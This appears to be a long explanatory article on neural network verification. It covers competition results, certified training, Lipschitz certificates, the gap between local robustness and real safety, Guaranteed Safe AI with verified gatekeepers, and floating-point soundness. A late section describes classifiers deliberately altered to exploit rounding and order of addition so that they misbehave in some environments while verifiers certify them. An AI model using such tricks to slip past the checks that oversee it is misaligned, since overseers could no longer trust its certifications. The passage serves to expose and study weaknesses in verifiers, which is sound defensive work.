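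Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The two in the contest have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unaltered test images correctly, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 transformer problems unresolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so the contest was unlikely to expose a false proof.

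One set of 180 properties covered small image classifiers that researchers had trained in three ways, two of them meant to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN proved 25 of the properties and refuted 127. A faster verifier could not have proved those 127, because the networks don't satisfy them.

The contest is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools in the final ranking and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The choice of machines was the same as in 2026. VGG-16 was in a secondary track in 2025. By 2026, at least half of the participants wanted it in the main track, and α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 property.

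### Large networks and small input sets

VGG-16 has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the small transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every problem about it, partly because the input was allowed to change so little. Some of the 18 properties cover changes to a single pixel of one photograph, and others cover small changes to all of its pixels.

A small input set makes bound propagation more precise because fewer units are undecided and the lines around those that remain fit more tightly. If a unit's input can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the upper line sits 0.5 above the true output at its worst point. If the range shrinks to ±0.01, the gap shrinks to 0.005. An engineer can therefore make almost any network verifiable by choosing a small enough input set.

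Some problems in the competition cover only very small sets of inputs. In one benchmark, an indoor robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees, and the network must still recognise the object. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems. Proofs about such small movements provide little evidence of how the network would perform as a robot drives across a room.

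The number of inputs a proof covers can be misleading. Each small colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. If an attacker may change each value by up to two steps, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ altered versions of one image. A proof that covers all of them still covers only about one in 10⁵²⁵¹ of all possible images of that size. Most possible images are random noise, so neither number measures how much of a system's actual use the proof covers.

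Some networks with few inputs can be verified over the entire permitted range of every input. One set of problems in the competition involves determining whether a safety condition holds over that whole range for control networks with two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems. It also settled all 32 problems about a special type of network with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, again over the whole range. Advocates of verification have such complete coverage in mind when they contrast it with testing. The 2026 competition included no comparable problems for images.

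Verifying an image classifier's local robustness also requires a separate proof for every new image. A limit of 100 seconds per proof is manageable in a laboratory, but a car's camera running at 30 frames a second takes 3,000 pictures in that time.

### The accuracy cost of certified training

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the network's output over a small region around each training image and adds a penalty to the loss if those bounds allow a wrong answer. The resulting network tends to be more robust and easier to bound.

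It is also less accurate. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with a recent method of this kind and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

| Images, and largest change to each colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
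|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 without trying to make them provable have exceeded 95% accuracy for years. A developer who wants guarantees against changes of 2/255 therefore loses about ten percentage points of ordinary accuracy and still has no proof for a third of the test images. When the guarantees cover changes of 8/255, about 3% of the brightness scale, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. That would be a bad tradeoff for most safety-critical systems unless attacks are a much bigger danger than ordinary mistakes.

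In the first two rows, the wide network is more accurate on unaltered images, but its certified accuracy is almost six points lower. It may well be the more robust of the two, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.3% of its images. If all of those were robust, its certified accuracy would rise to about 75%. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, using almost 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Ladner and colleagues include Kaulen's warning that better training has limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees with a reasonable amount of computing.

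Certified accuracy is also partly a statistical result. The 66% is estimated from 10,000 images, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. As with any test result, how well it predicts performance in service depends on how well those images represent the ones the network will see there.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Some researchers avoid the search altogether by limiting how sharply a network can respond to its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of this work. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a classifier with a known L, the gap between the highest score and the runner-up gives a certificate directly. If engineers measure changes by ordinary straight-line distance, the radius is

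(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

If L = 1 and the gap is 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. For a CIFAR-10 image with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker staying within that radius could change one value by about a third of its range, or all 3,072 values by 1.6 steps out of 255 each, without altering the network's answer.

The calculation needs only the scores the network has already produced, so a system could compute a certificate for every image it processes in service. Brau and colleagues consider complete verification too slow to do this on any network of interesting size.

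L is hard to determine. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe upper limit, but for an ordinary network this limit is usually far too high. If each of 20 layers could double a change, the product would be about a million, and the certificate would be a million times smaller than with L = 1. Designers therefore build layers that can't amplify a change, which keeps the product at or below 1. Standard attention layers, which transformers rely on, have no finite constant unless designers modify them.

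This method avoids NP-completeness by solving an easier problem. The certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that changes the answer, and the true distance may be much larger. The network also has to learn to separate its scores widely despite the restriction, or the certificates will be too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues report that increasingly expressive designs have narrowed the gap between the robustness networks show under attack and the robustness researchers can guarantee.

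### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about ordinary software have traditionally been expensive for a different reason: experts had to write them. That cost has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length as 180 million lines.

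The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the places where such tests enter the code. They establish that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers wrote into the code). They assume inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design. The proofs don't cover a library compiled for another kind of processor, because its machine code is different, and they don't show that a library's output is correct.

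Other projects provide similar evidence. Theorem translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from one proof language to another with about two days of human work, and estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days.

The same savings are unlikely for neural networks, because nobody was writing their proofs by hand. When α,β-CROWN proves a property, the proof is essentially the list of cases it split the problem into, with a bound for each. The amount of computation depends on the number of cases, which an AI model that writes proofs fluently doesn't reduce.

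AI can reduce the work of building verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built a tool called vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It came second in the 2026 competition, with 3,108 correct answers to α,β-CROWN's 3,164, and received no penalties for wrong answers. The team thinks its method of branching on GPUs may be new. Better algorithms and hardware have already cut some ACAS Xu proofs from days to seconds, so AI systems that help invent algorithms could reduce computing time as well. Because verification is NP-complete, no one can promise such gains for every network, but large gains are still possible on the networks engineers use.

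Safety arguments could also benefit from cheaper proofs about the conventional software around a network, such as code that checks whether a sensor reading lies inside the verified range and code that overrides a dangerous command. Manufacturers that could never afford such proofs before may soon use them routinely.

The work of specification is harder to reduce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs take less effort, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the OSS-Fuzz project supports their point. "The program doesn't crash" is a useful requirement for almost any software, and the existing tests already showed where to apply it. That requirement wouldn't catch a neural network mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow, because the network still returns a list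 of numbers as usual.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) identifies two difficulties in writing specifications. The first is clerical, because in the format the competition used until recently, stating local robustness for a single small image took a couple of thousand lines, and a specification could refer to only one network. A new version of the format, released in 2026, allows several networks and more complex properties, and AI can presumably write most of the lines. The second difficulty is conceptual, because in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Researchers usually settle for small regions around the images they already have.

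## Is the proved property the one that matters for safety?

A pedestrian detector should report a pedestrian whenever one is in view. Nobody knows how to write that requirement as a formula, so nobody can prove that a network meets it. Verifiers prove other properties, usually local robustness, and an assessor has to judge how closely those properties relate to safety.

### Why "pedestrian" has no formula

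For a pedestrian detector, the required output is easy to specify, because the label "pedestrian" must get the highest score, but the set of inputs is hard to specify. It would have to contain every array of pixel values that a camera could record with a pedestrian in view, and no others. It would include a child in a dinosaur costume and a man half hidden behind a van at dusk, but exclude a life-size poster of a footballer. A rule that sorted images this way would itself be a working detector, so an engineer who could write it wouldn't need to train one.

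*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) raised this problem for the main safety standard for car electronics. The standard assumes that engineers can completely specify what each component must do and then check the component against that specification. But "pedestrian" is a human category, and the analysis suggests that recognising pedestrians may be "inherently unspecifiable". It recommends relaxing the demand for complete specifications of functions that depend on perception.

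A set of training images doesn't fully specify what a network should do, because it doesn't give the right answer for any image outside the set. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a network may also learn incidental details of its training set, that dangerous situations are often too rare to be well represented even in a representative set, and that road conditions drift away from those in the images. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports the conclusion that engineers can't fully verify perception, and that tests of it are generally incomplete too.

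Local robustness requires only that the network's answer stay the same for images within a chosen distance of a given image. Researchers can state this requirement without defining a pedestrian, so they can apply it to any classifier and any image. Cordeiro and colleagues call it a geometric property, meaning that it doesn't refer to what the data represent.

Local robustness is only a good substitute for correctness if the network labels the original image correctly and every image within the set distance deserves the same label. The second condition can fail even for small distances. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers four pixels and differs from the road behind by 14% of the brightness scale. Changing those pixels to match the road moves the image by a straight-line distance of just under 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A network with a certificate of radius 0.5 must still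 label the image "pedestrian", even though the pedestrian is no longer in it.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees a minimum distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers often misleadingly describe this as a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two distances are the same only if the model's current label is right. The paper's Theorem 1 states that both correct and incorrect answers can have certificates, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has attacked the input.

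A classifier that labels every image "no pedestrian" would miss every pedestrian but could still have a high certified accuracy. Altering an image can't change its answer, so a verifier could truthfully certify the answer as robust for every image, at any radius. If 95% of a car's camera images contain no pedestrian, the classifier would be both correct and certified on those images. Its certified accuracy would then be 95%, far above the figures for real image classifiers in the 2026 competition.

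An attacked input can have a larger certified radius than the original. Suppose a detector reads one number and reports "obstacle" below zero and "clear" above it. A real obstacle produces a reading of −0.1, and the detector correctly reports "obstacle" with a certified radius of 0.1. An attacker then shifts the reading to 0.3, and the detector reports "clear" with a certified radius of 0.3.

That certificate is still useful if engineers know the attacker's limits. If no attacker can move a reading by as much as 0.3, the original reading must also have been above zero, so no attack changed the answer. The attacker in the example exceeded that limit by moving the reading 0.4. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees a constant answer against attackers who stay within the certified distance. Engineers still need separate evidence that attackers will stay within it and that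 the network's answer was right before any attack.

Certificates can also help attackers who can see them, because they can skip searching for adversarial examples within each certified radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the network.

### How the choice of distance changes the guarantee

A certificate also depends on how engineers measure distance. The two common measures are L2, the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L∞, the largest change to any single value. An attacker who changes every pixel slightly makes a small L∞ change that can still add up to a large L2 change.

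Theorem 2 of Cullen and colleagues gives the exchange rate. If an image has d values and a certificate of radius r in the Lp distance, the certificate guarantees an Lq radius of only

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

A 32×32 colour image has d = 3,072 values. Converting from L2 to L∞ means setting p = 2 and 1/q = 0, so the factor is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an L∞ radius of about 0.009, which is 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. This is because changing every value by δ moves the image an L2 distance of δ√3072 ≈ 55.4δ, which reaches 0.5 when δ is about 0.009.

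The guarantee shrinks further as images get larger. The VGG-16 classifier in the 2026 competition takes 150,528 input values. If all of them change equally, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of one brightness level in each, so the guarantee would not rule out an attack that made every value one level brighter.

Converting an L∞ certificate to L2 also weakens the guarantee. An L∞ certificate of 2/255 covers a change of two levels to every value at once, which for the small image is an L2 distance of 0.43. But it guarantees an L2 radius of only 0.008, because an attacker can concentrate the change in one value, which leaves the certified set once it moves by more than two levels.

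The theorem describes the shape of the certified set. It doesn't show that attacks exist outside that set, and the network may be robust there too. It does give engineers a reason to choose a distance measure that matches the attacks they expect, but for some changes no measure of this kind is suitable. For example, shifting a checkerboard of single black and white pixels one pixel sideways changes every value from one end of the scale to the other. The image moves an L2 distance of 55.4, although a person would hardly notice. Cullen and colleagues observe that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts, which cameras on moving vehicles produce constantly.

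### From certified images to new ones

Suppose a manufacturer reports that a verifier certified 70% of 1,000 test images. The verifier has produced 700 separate proofs, each covering only images that stay within two brightness levels of one test image in every value. A new photograph will almost never fall within any of these ranges. Even a second picture of the same street, taken a moment later, will usually differ by more than two levels in at least one of its thousands of values.

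The 70% is therefore a sample estimate, like the certified accuracies in the competition, and it depends on how well the test images represent those in use. This would still be true if all 1,000 images were certified. By the 3/n rule, that result would support 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of images in use lack a certificate. Each certified image provides more evidence than an ordinary passed test because the certificate also covers small alterations, but establishing a given rate takes just as many successes.

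Khlaaf and Ryan make a similar objection in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for developers of autonomous vehicles. Engineers can't list every point around which a classifier should give a constant answer, because they can't predict every future input. Khlaaf and Ryan also consider the usual neighbourhoods around these points arbitrary, and find it unclear which safety claim, if any, a set of these proofs would support.

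Some networks, such as those with bounded sensitivity, can compute a certificate for every image in service, so their engineers don't have to infer which images have certificates. The engineers would still have to sample labelled images to find out how often the certified answers are wrong.

### The effect of the random seed

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied another source of uncertainty, the seed. This number determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the seed and stopping each run at 99.4% accuracy. They trained ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84%. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a five-minute limit per proof.

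The ten MNIST networks had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the number of images the verifier could certify varied widely between them. The table gives results for all three MNIST settings and three of the six Mars settings. The last column shows how well a network's score on the first 50 images predicted its score on the other 50.

| Images | Largest change to each value | Average share certified | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
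|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

The MNIST result is hard to explain by chance. With 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of at most about five points among equally certifiable networks. The Mars results are much less clear, because in five of the six settings the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, close to that limit. The low correlation of 0.31 is also weak evidence, because with only ten networks it is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

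Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness that reported improvements of between 2 and 10 percentage points, none with a confidence interval. They argue from their own results that differences between seeds could be as large as these improvements, which is a good reason to report results for several seeds. But the 11 papers propose ways to make networks more certifiable, whereas Le and Cao trained theirs in the ordinary way, and specially trained networks may vary less. Part of the variation Le and Cao found may also come from time-outs on images that are in fact robust.

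If a verifier has certified an image for the network that a manufacturer will install, that proof holds regardless of what another seed would have produced. The study's results matter when the manufacturer retrains, because a new network with the same design, data and accuracy could lose most of the old one's certificates. Engineers therefore have to run the verifier again.

A manufacturer could respond by training ten networks with different seeds and keeping the most certifiable. Le and Cao object that this tunes the seed on the test results, and that the chosen network may not do as well on other images. They are right if the manufacturer reports the score used to choose the network. The objection is much weaker if the manufacturer measures the chosen network again on fresh images, and on MNIST the best networks in one half of the test set were also the best in the other.

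### Specifications closer to safety

Small control networks have much better specifications. The inputs to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation in physical terms. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for the first verification study. Khlaaf and Ryan have doubts about local robustness, but they call this kind of verification promising for well-specified systems that engineers could also have programmed traditionally.

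Even these properties can be weak. A network that always advised a hard left turn would satisfy the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft approaches head-on, even when turning left would cause a collision. The rule is also an open-loop property, meaning that it constrains each decision separately, but keeping the aircraft apart depends on a sequence of decisions. Engineers need a set of properties that together rule out the dangerous behaviour, and somebody has to judge whether the set is complete.

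For images, engineers can replace the ball of small pixel changes with changes that happen in the world. The input set can contain every rotation of an image by up to ten degrees or, for simple fog, every blend of the image with a uniform grey, from no grey up to 30%. At 30%, a dark pixel with value 0.2 blended with grey of value 0.8 becomes 0.38, a change of 46 brightness levels. A proof about the fog set covers far larger changes than the usual certificates do, but only along one line through the space of images. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a realistic version would also need the distance to everything in the picture.

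A generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image, could cover more variation. The numbers control features such as lighting or a pedestrian's position. Engineers can connect the model to the front of the classifier and use a verifier to check every list of numbers in a given range. This problem is larger but still well defined. However, the proof covers only images the generative model can produce, so if it never produces a person in a wheelchair, the classifier could miss every wheelchair user despite the proof. Engineers would have to test the generative model against real photographs.

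Physics provides partial specifications too. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests filtering out false detections with the rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. A program can check this rule easily, but the check can't find a pedestrian the network has missed, and a missed pedestrian is usually more dangerous than a false detection.

Grese and Pasareanu's *Verification of the learned model*, a companion to Khlaaf and Ryan's guidance, describes two other ways to make proofs more relevant. One is to rule out a particular wrong answer. For a network that predicts whether a driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast, a verifier could prove that no small change to the input turns "fast" into "slow". In a car that hands control back to its driver, proving that "slow" never becomes "fast" would presumably matter more.

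Their other suggestion is to verify larger regions. An algorithm groups examples that are close together and share a label, and a verifier then looks for a radius around each group's centre within which the network gives only that label. The car could check while driving whether a new input falls inside one of these regions. This specification uses labelled data, but it assumes that the points between the examples should have the same label as the examples.

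A weak property can still be worth proving, because the proof rules out one type of failure. Cullen and colleagues accept this, although they worry that users will expect more protection than they get. The proof's value depends on how much of the danger comes from that type of failure. If small pixel changes cause 2% of a detector's dangerous errors, ruling out those errors leaves the other 98%. If the system reads images that strangers upload, and attackers have no easier method, the same proof might remove most of the danger.

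Testing also needs a standard of correctness, but a less demanding one. A person can label 10,000 photographs "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" without being able to define the word, and a tester needs labels only for the images in the test. Even if some labels are wrong, labelled tests measure whether the detector finds pedestrians, which a local robustness proof does not. This is a strong reason to give testing more weight for perception.

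### Specifying harm for general AI systems

Chatbots and AI agents make the specification problem harder, because they can affect the world in far more ways than a pedestrian detector. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless argued that the developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, and that tests alone can't supply them. Their proposal has three parts:

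- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

A verifier without a world model can only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. It can't establish whether an output will cause harm, because that also depends on circumstances outside the network. For example, the same paragraph of chemical advice can be harmless to one reader and deadly to another.

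Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written formulas for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions, are at level 3, and level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context. They acknowledge that specifications get harder to write as systems become more general, and give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. A robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to identify its beliefs.

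Level 4 is a compromise in which a logical formula refers to concepts that neural networks have learned. An engineer could write "the car never hits a pedestrian" and use a network to identify pedestrians. The proof would then be only as reliable as that network's classifications, and the evidence for their accuracy would come largely from labelled examples.

Critics doubt that anyone can model either the world or harm well enough. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything dangerous. One critic says that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the biological knowledge required to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Misinformation may be even harder to specify, since an authentic photograph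 can mislead people if it appears in the wrong context.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In their simplest example, the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If a verifier proves a system safe for n steps according to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁴, this gives about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. For most of the world, ε would have to be estimated from observation. By the arithmetic for failure-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 independent steps on which the model is right. The guarantee is therefore limited by the statistical evidence for the model.

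They also argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because other people can then inspect the assumptions. It doesn't help much if nobody can state an accurate assumption about how millions of users will respond to a chatbot.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, argues that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the exact temperature. For a virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and no one needs to simulate a whole body. Prohibiting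 every virus that fails this check would also prohibit some useful gene therapies.

This kind of caution makes proofs easier but can make them useless. A model that allows for every possible reaction to a chatbot's answer would include harmful reactions to almost any answer, so only a silent chatbot could be proved safe. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and informative. He also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to defend the method's feasibility, but general AI systems to explain its importance.

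Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gave a different answer in the same discussion. He said a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the verified part of the machine would prevent it from making any others. He and his colleagues had never proposed that a program decide which DNA is safe. A program can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list. The board would still have to make the difficult judgement about which sequences are safe, and scientists would have to wait for approval before making anything new. That delay may be worth accepting for dangerous equipment, but it's hard to imagine an equivalent list of approved sentences for a chatbot.

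Ammann concedes much of this. She doesn't think the method is promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and recommends it for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. That is a large and valuable range of uses, but it excludes many of the systems people worry about most.

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI was advancing faster than expected, so the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems and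 build better verification tools for general ones. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the changes to the pace of AI and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to the difficulty of specifying harm. But engineers can write their most exact specifications for software, so the new focus also avoids the hardest part of the dispute.

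The plan still treats specifications as a central problem. Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore funding tools that help people audit a specification by showing them edge cases and counterexamples. This amounts to testing the specification before relying on a proof that a system meets it.

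## Does a proof still hold for the network as deployed?

Even with the right specification, a proof may not hold for the network a product runs. Most verifiers analyse the network as a mathematical function over the real numbers, while the product runs a program that rounds the result of almost every calculation. The proof can fail because the verifier contains an error, because the deployed arithmetic differs from the arithmetic in the proof, or because somebody has built the network to exploit that difference.

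### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can represent only even whole numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example of how this makes a result depend on the order of operations. A computer that calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³ and outputs 0. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it outputs 1. In the 32-bit format that most networks use, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

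Each unit in a network may add up hundreds of products, and the network's mathematical definition doesn't specify the order of addition. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and on parallel hardware it can change from one run to the next. The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input on different machines, or in different runs on one machine.

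Rounding can also break a property that is true of the real-number function. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a unit that computes x/(|x| + 1). Its output should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, but this isn't enough for practical soundness. For 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, no step needs rounding, so the verifier's lower and upper bounds are both exactly 1. A program that adds the 1 before subtracting 2⁵³ outputs 0,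 outside those bounds. If the verifier had used that order, its bounds would have been 0 and 2, which contain both answers.

If the deployed program always adds numbers in one known order, a verifier can follow the same order and its bounds will hold. Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds are not guaranteed to hold when the order is unknown or can vary. They suspect that finding the order that gives the most extreme result is NP-hard in general.

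### A network altered to mislead verifiers

To show that the gap matters, Szász and colleagues altered a handwritten-digit classifier that had 98.11% accuracy. They added small components that react to rounding, so that the network works normally in some computing environments but its accuracy falls to 0.11% in others. Two versions react to the precision of the arithmetic and three to the order of addition. They ran the order-sensitive versions in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor, and batches of one or ten images.

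They then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers in ten set-ups: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono, GCP-CROWN and three configurations of β-CROWN. (GCP-CROWN and β-CROWN are both part of α,β-CROWN.) Each set-up tried to certify 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none, so a set-up missed the alteration if it certified any.

| What the alteration reacts to | Environments where the network misbehaved | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
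|---|---|---|
| Precision | one of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The precision result looks the worst but is the easiest to avoid. In each case the network misbehaved at a precision that the verifier wasn't using, so engineers can avoid the problem by verifying at the precision of the finished product. The hardest version misbehaved in none of the eight environments, but Szász and colleagues still count it against the verifiers because nobody can easily list every order that a complicated system might use. The harder version is the most troubling of the three, since six set-ups certified a network that failed on ordinary hardware. The other four caught it, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck because the methods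 offer no guarantee.

### False proofs from the verifier's own errors

A verifier is itself a program, and it can be wrong even about the real-number network. Szász and colleagues tested their verifiers on a network that Zombori and colleagues designed in 2021 to cause numerical errors inside the verifier. Of the eight set-ups that gave a result, three wrongly certified the network. All three use numerical optimisation, which can make its own rounding errors.

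Ordinary programming mistakes also cause false proofs. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to contain 206 counterexamples that strong standard searches couldn't find. Three of the four verifiers they tested "proved" properties that the planted counterexamples violate. α,β-CROWN did this for up to 10 of the 206. Its bound calculations were correct only when two settings of a common type of layer were equal, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they weren't. NeuralSAT had the same bug because it used the same library. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

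The developers fixed that bug. A 2023 version of a third tool, Marabou, gave false proofs for 29 of the planted counterexamples, and its developers could only guess at the cause. In that year's competition, Marabou also reported proofs for every problem in the vision-transformer set, and the organisers later found those results unsound. The fourth tool, PyRAT, gave no false proofs. Despite the failures, Zhou and colleagues consider established verifiers sound in most cases.

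The annual competition now keeps part of the record of false proofs that Littlewood and Strigini found missing in 2011. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. Five of the 13 tools had none. Not all of these incorrect results are false proofs, because the counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one. The counts may also miss some false proofs, because the organisers can usually identify one only when another tool finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN's one error in more than 3,000 answers is encouraging, but an assessor can't apply that rate to a new network with unusual layers.

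Rounding also makes it harder to decide which tool is right when two disagree. In earlier competitions the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the property only within a small tolerance, so they could mark both tools correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026 they have run every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof.

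### How often rounding causes failures by accident

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for accidental failures in three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. The certifier makes no rounding errors itself but treats the network as a real-number function. Murray found false certificates for all three networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At radii people would use in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found no failures. The search could have missed some, but 32-bit rounding errors are tiny and most of the certificates had larger margins than they needed.

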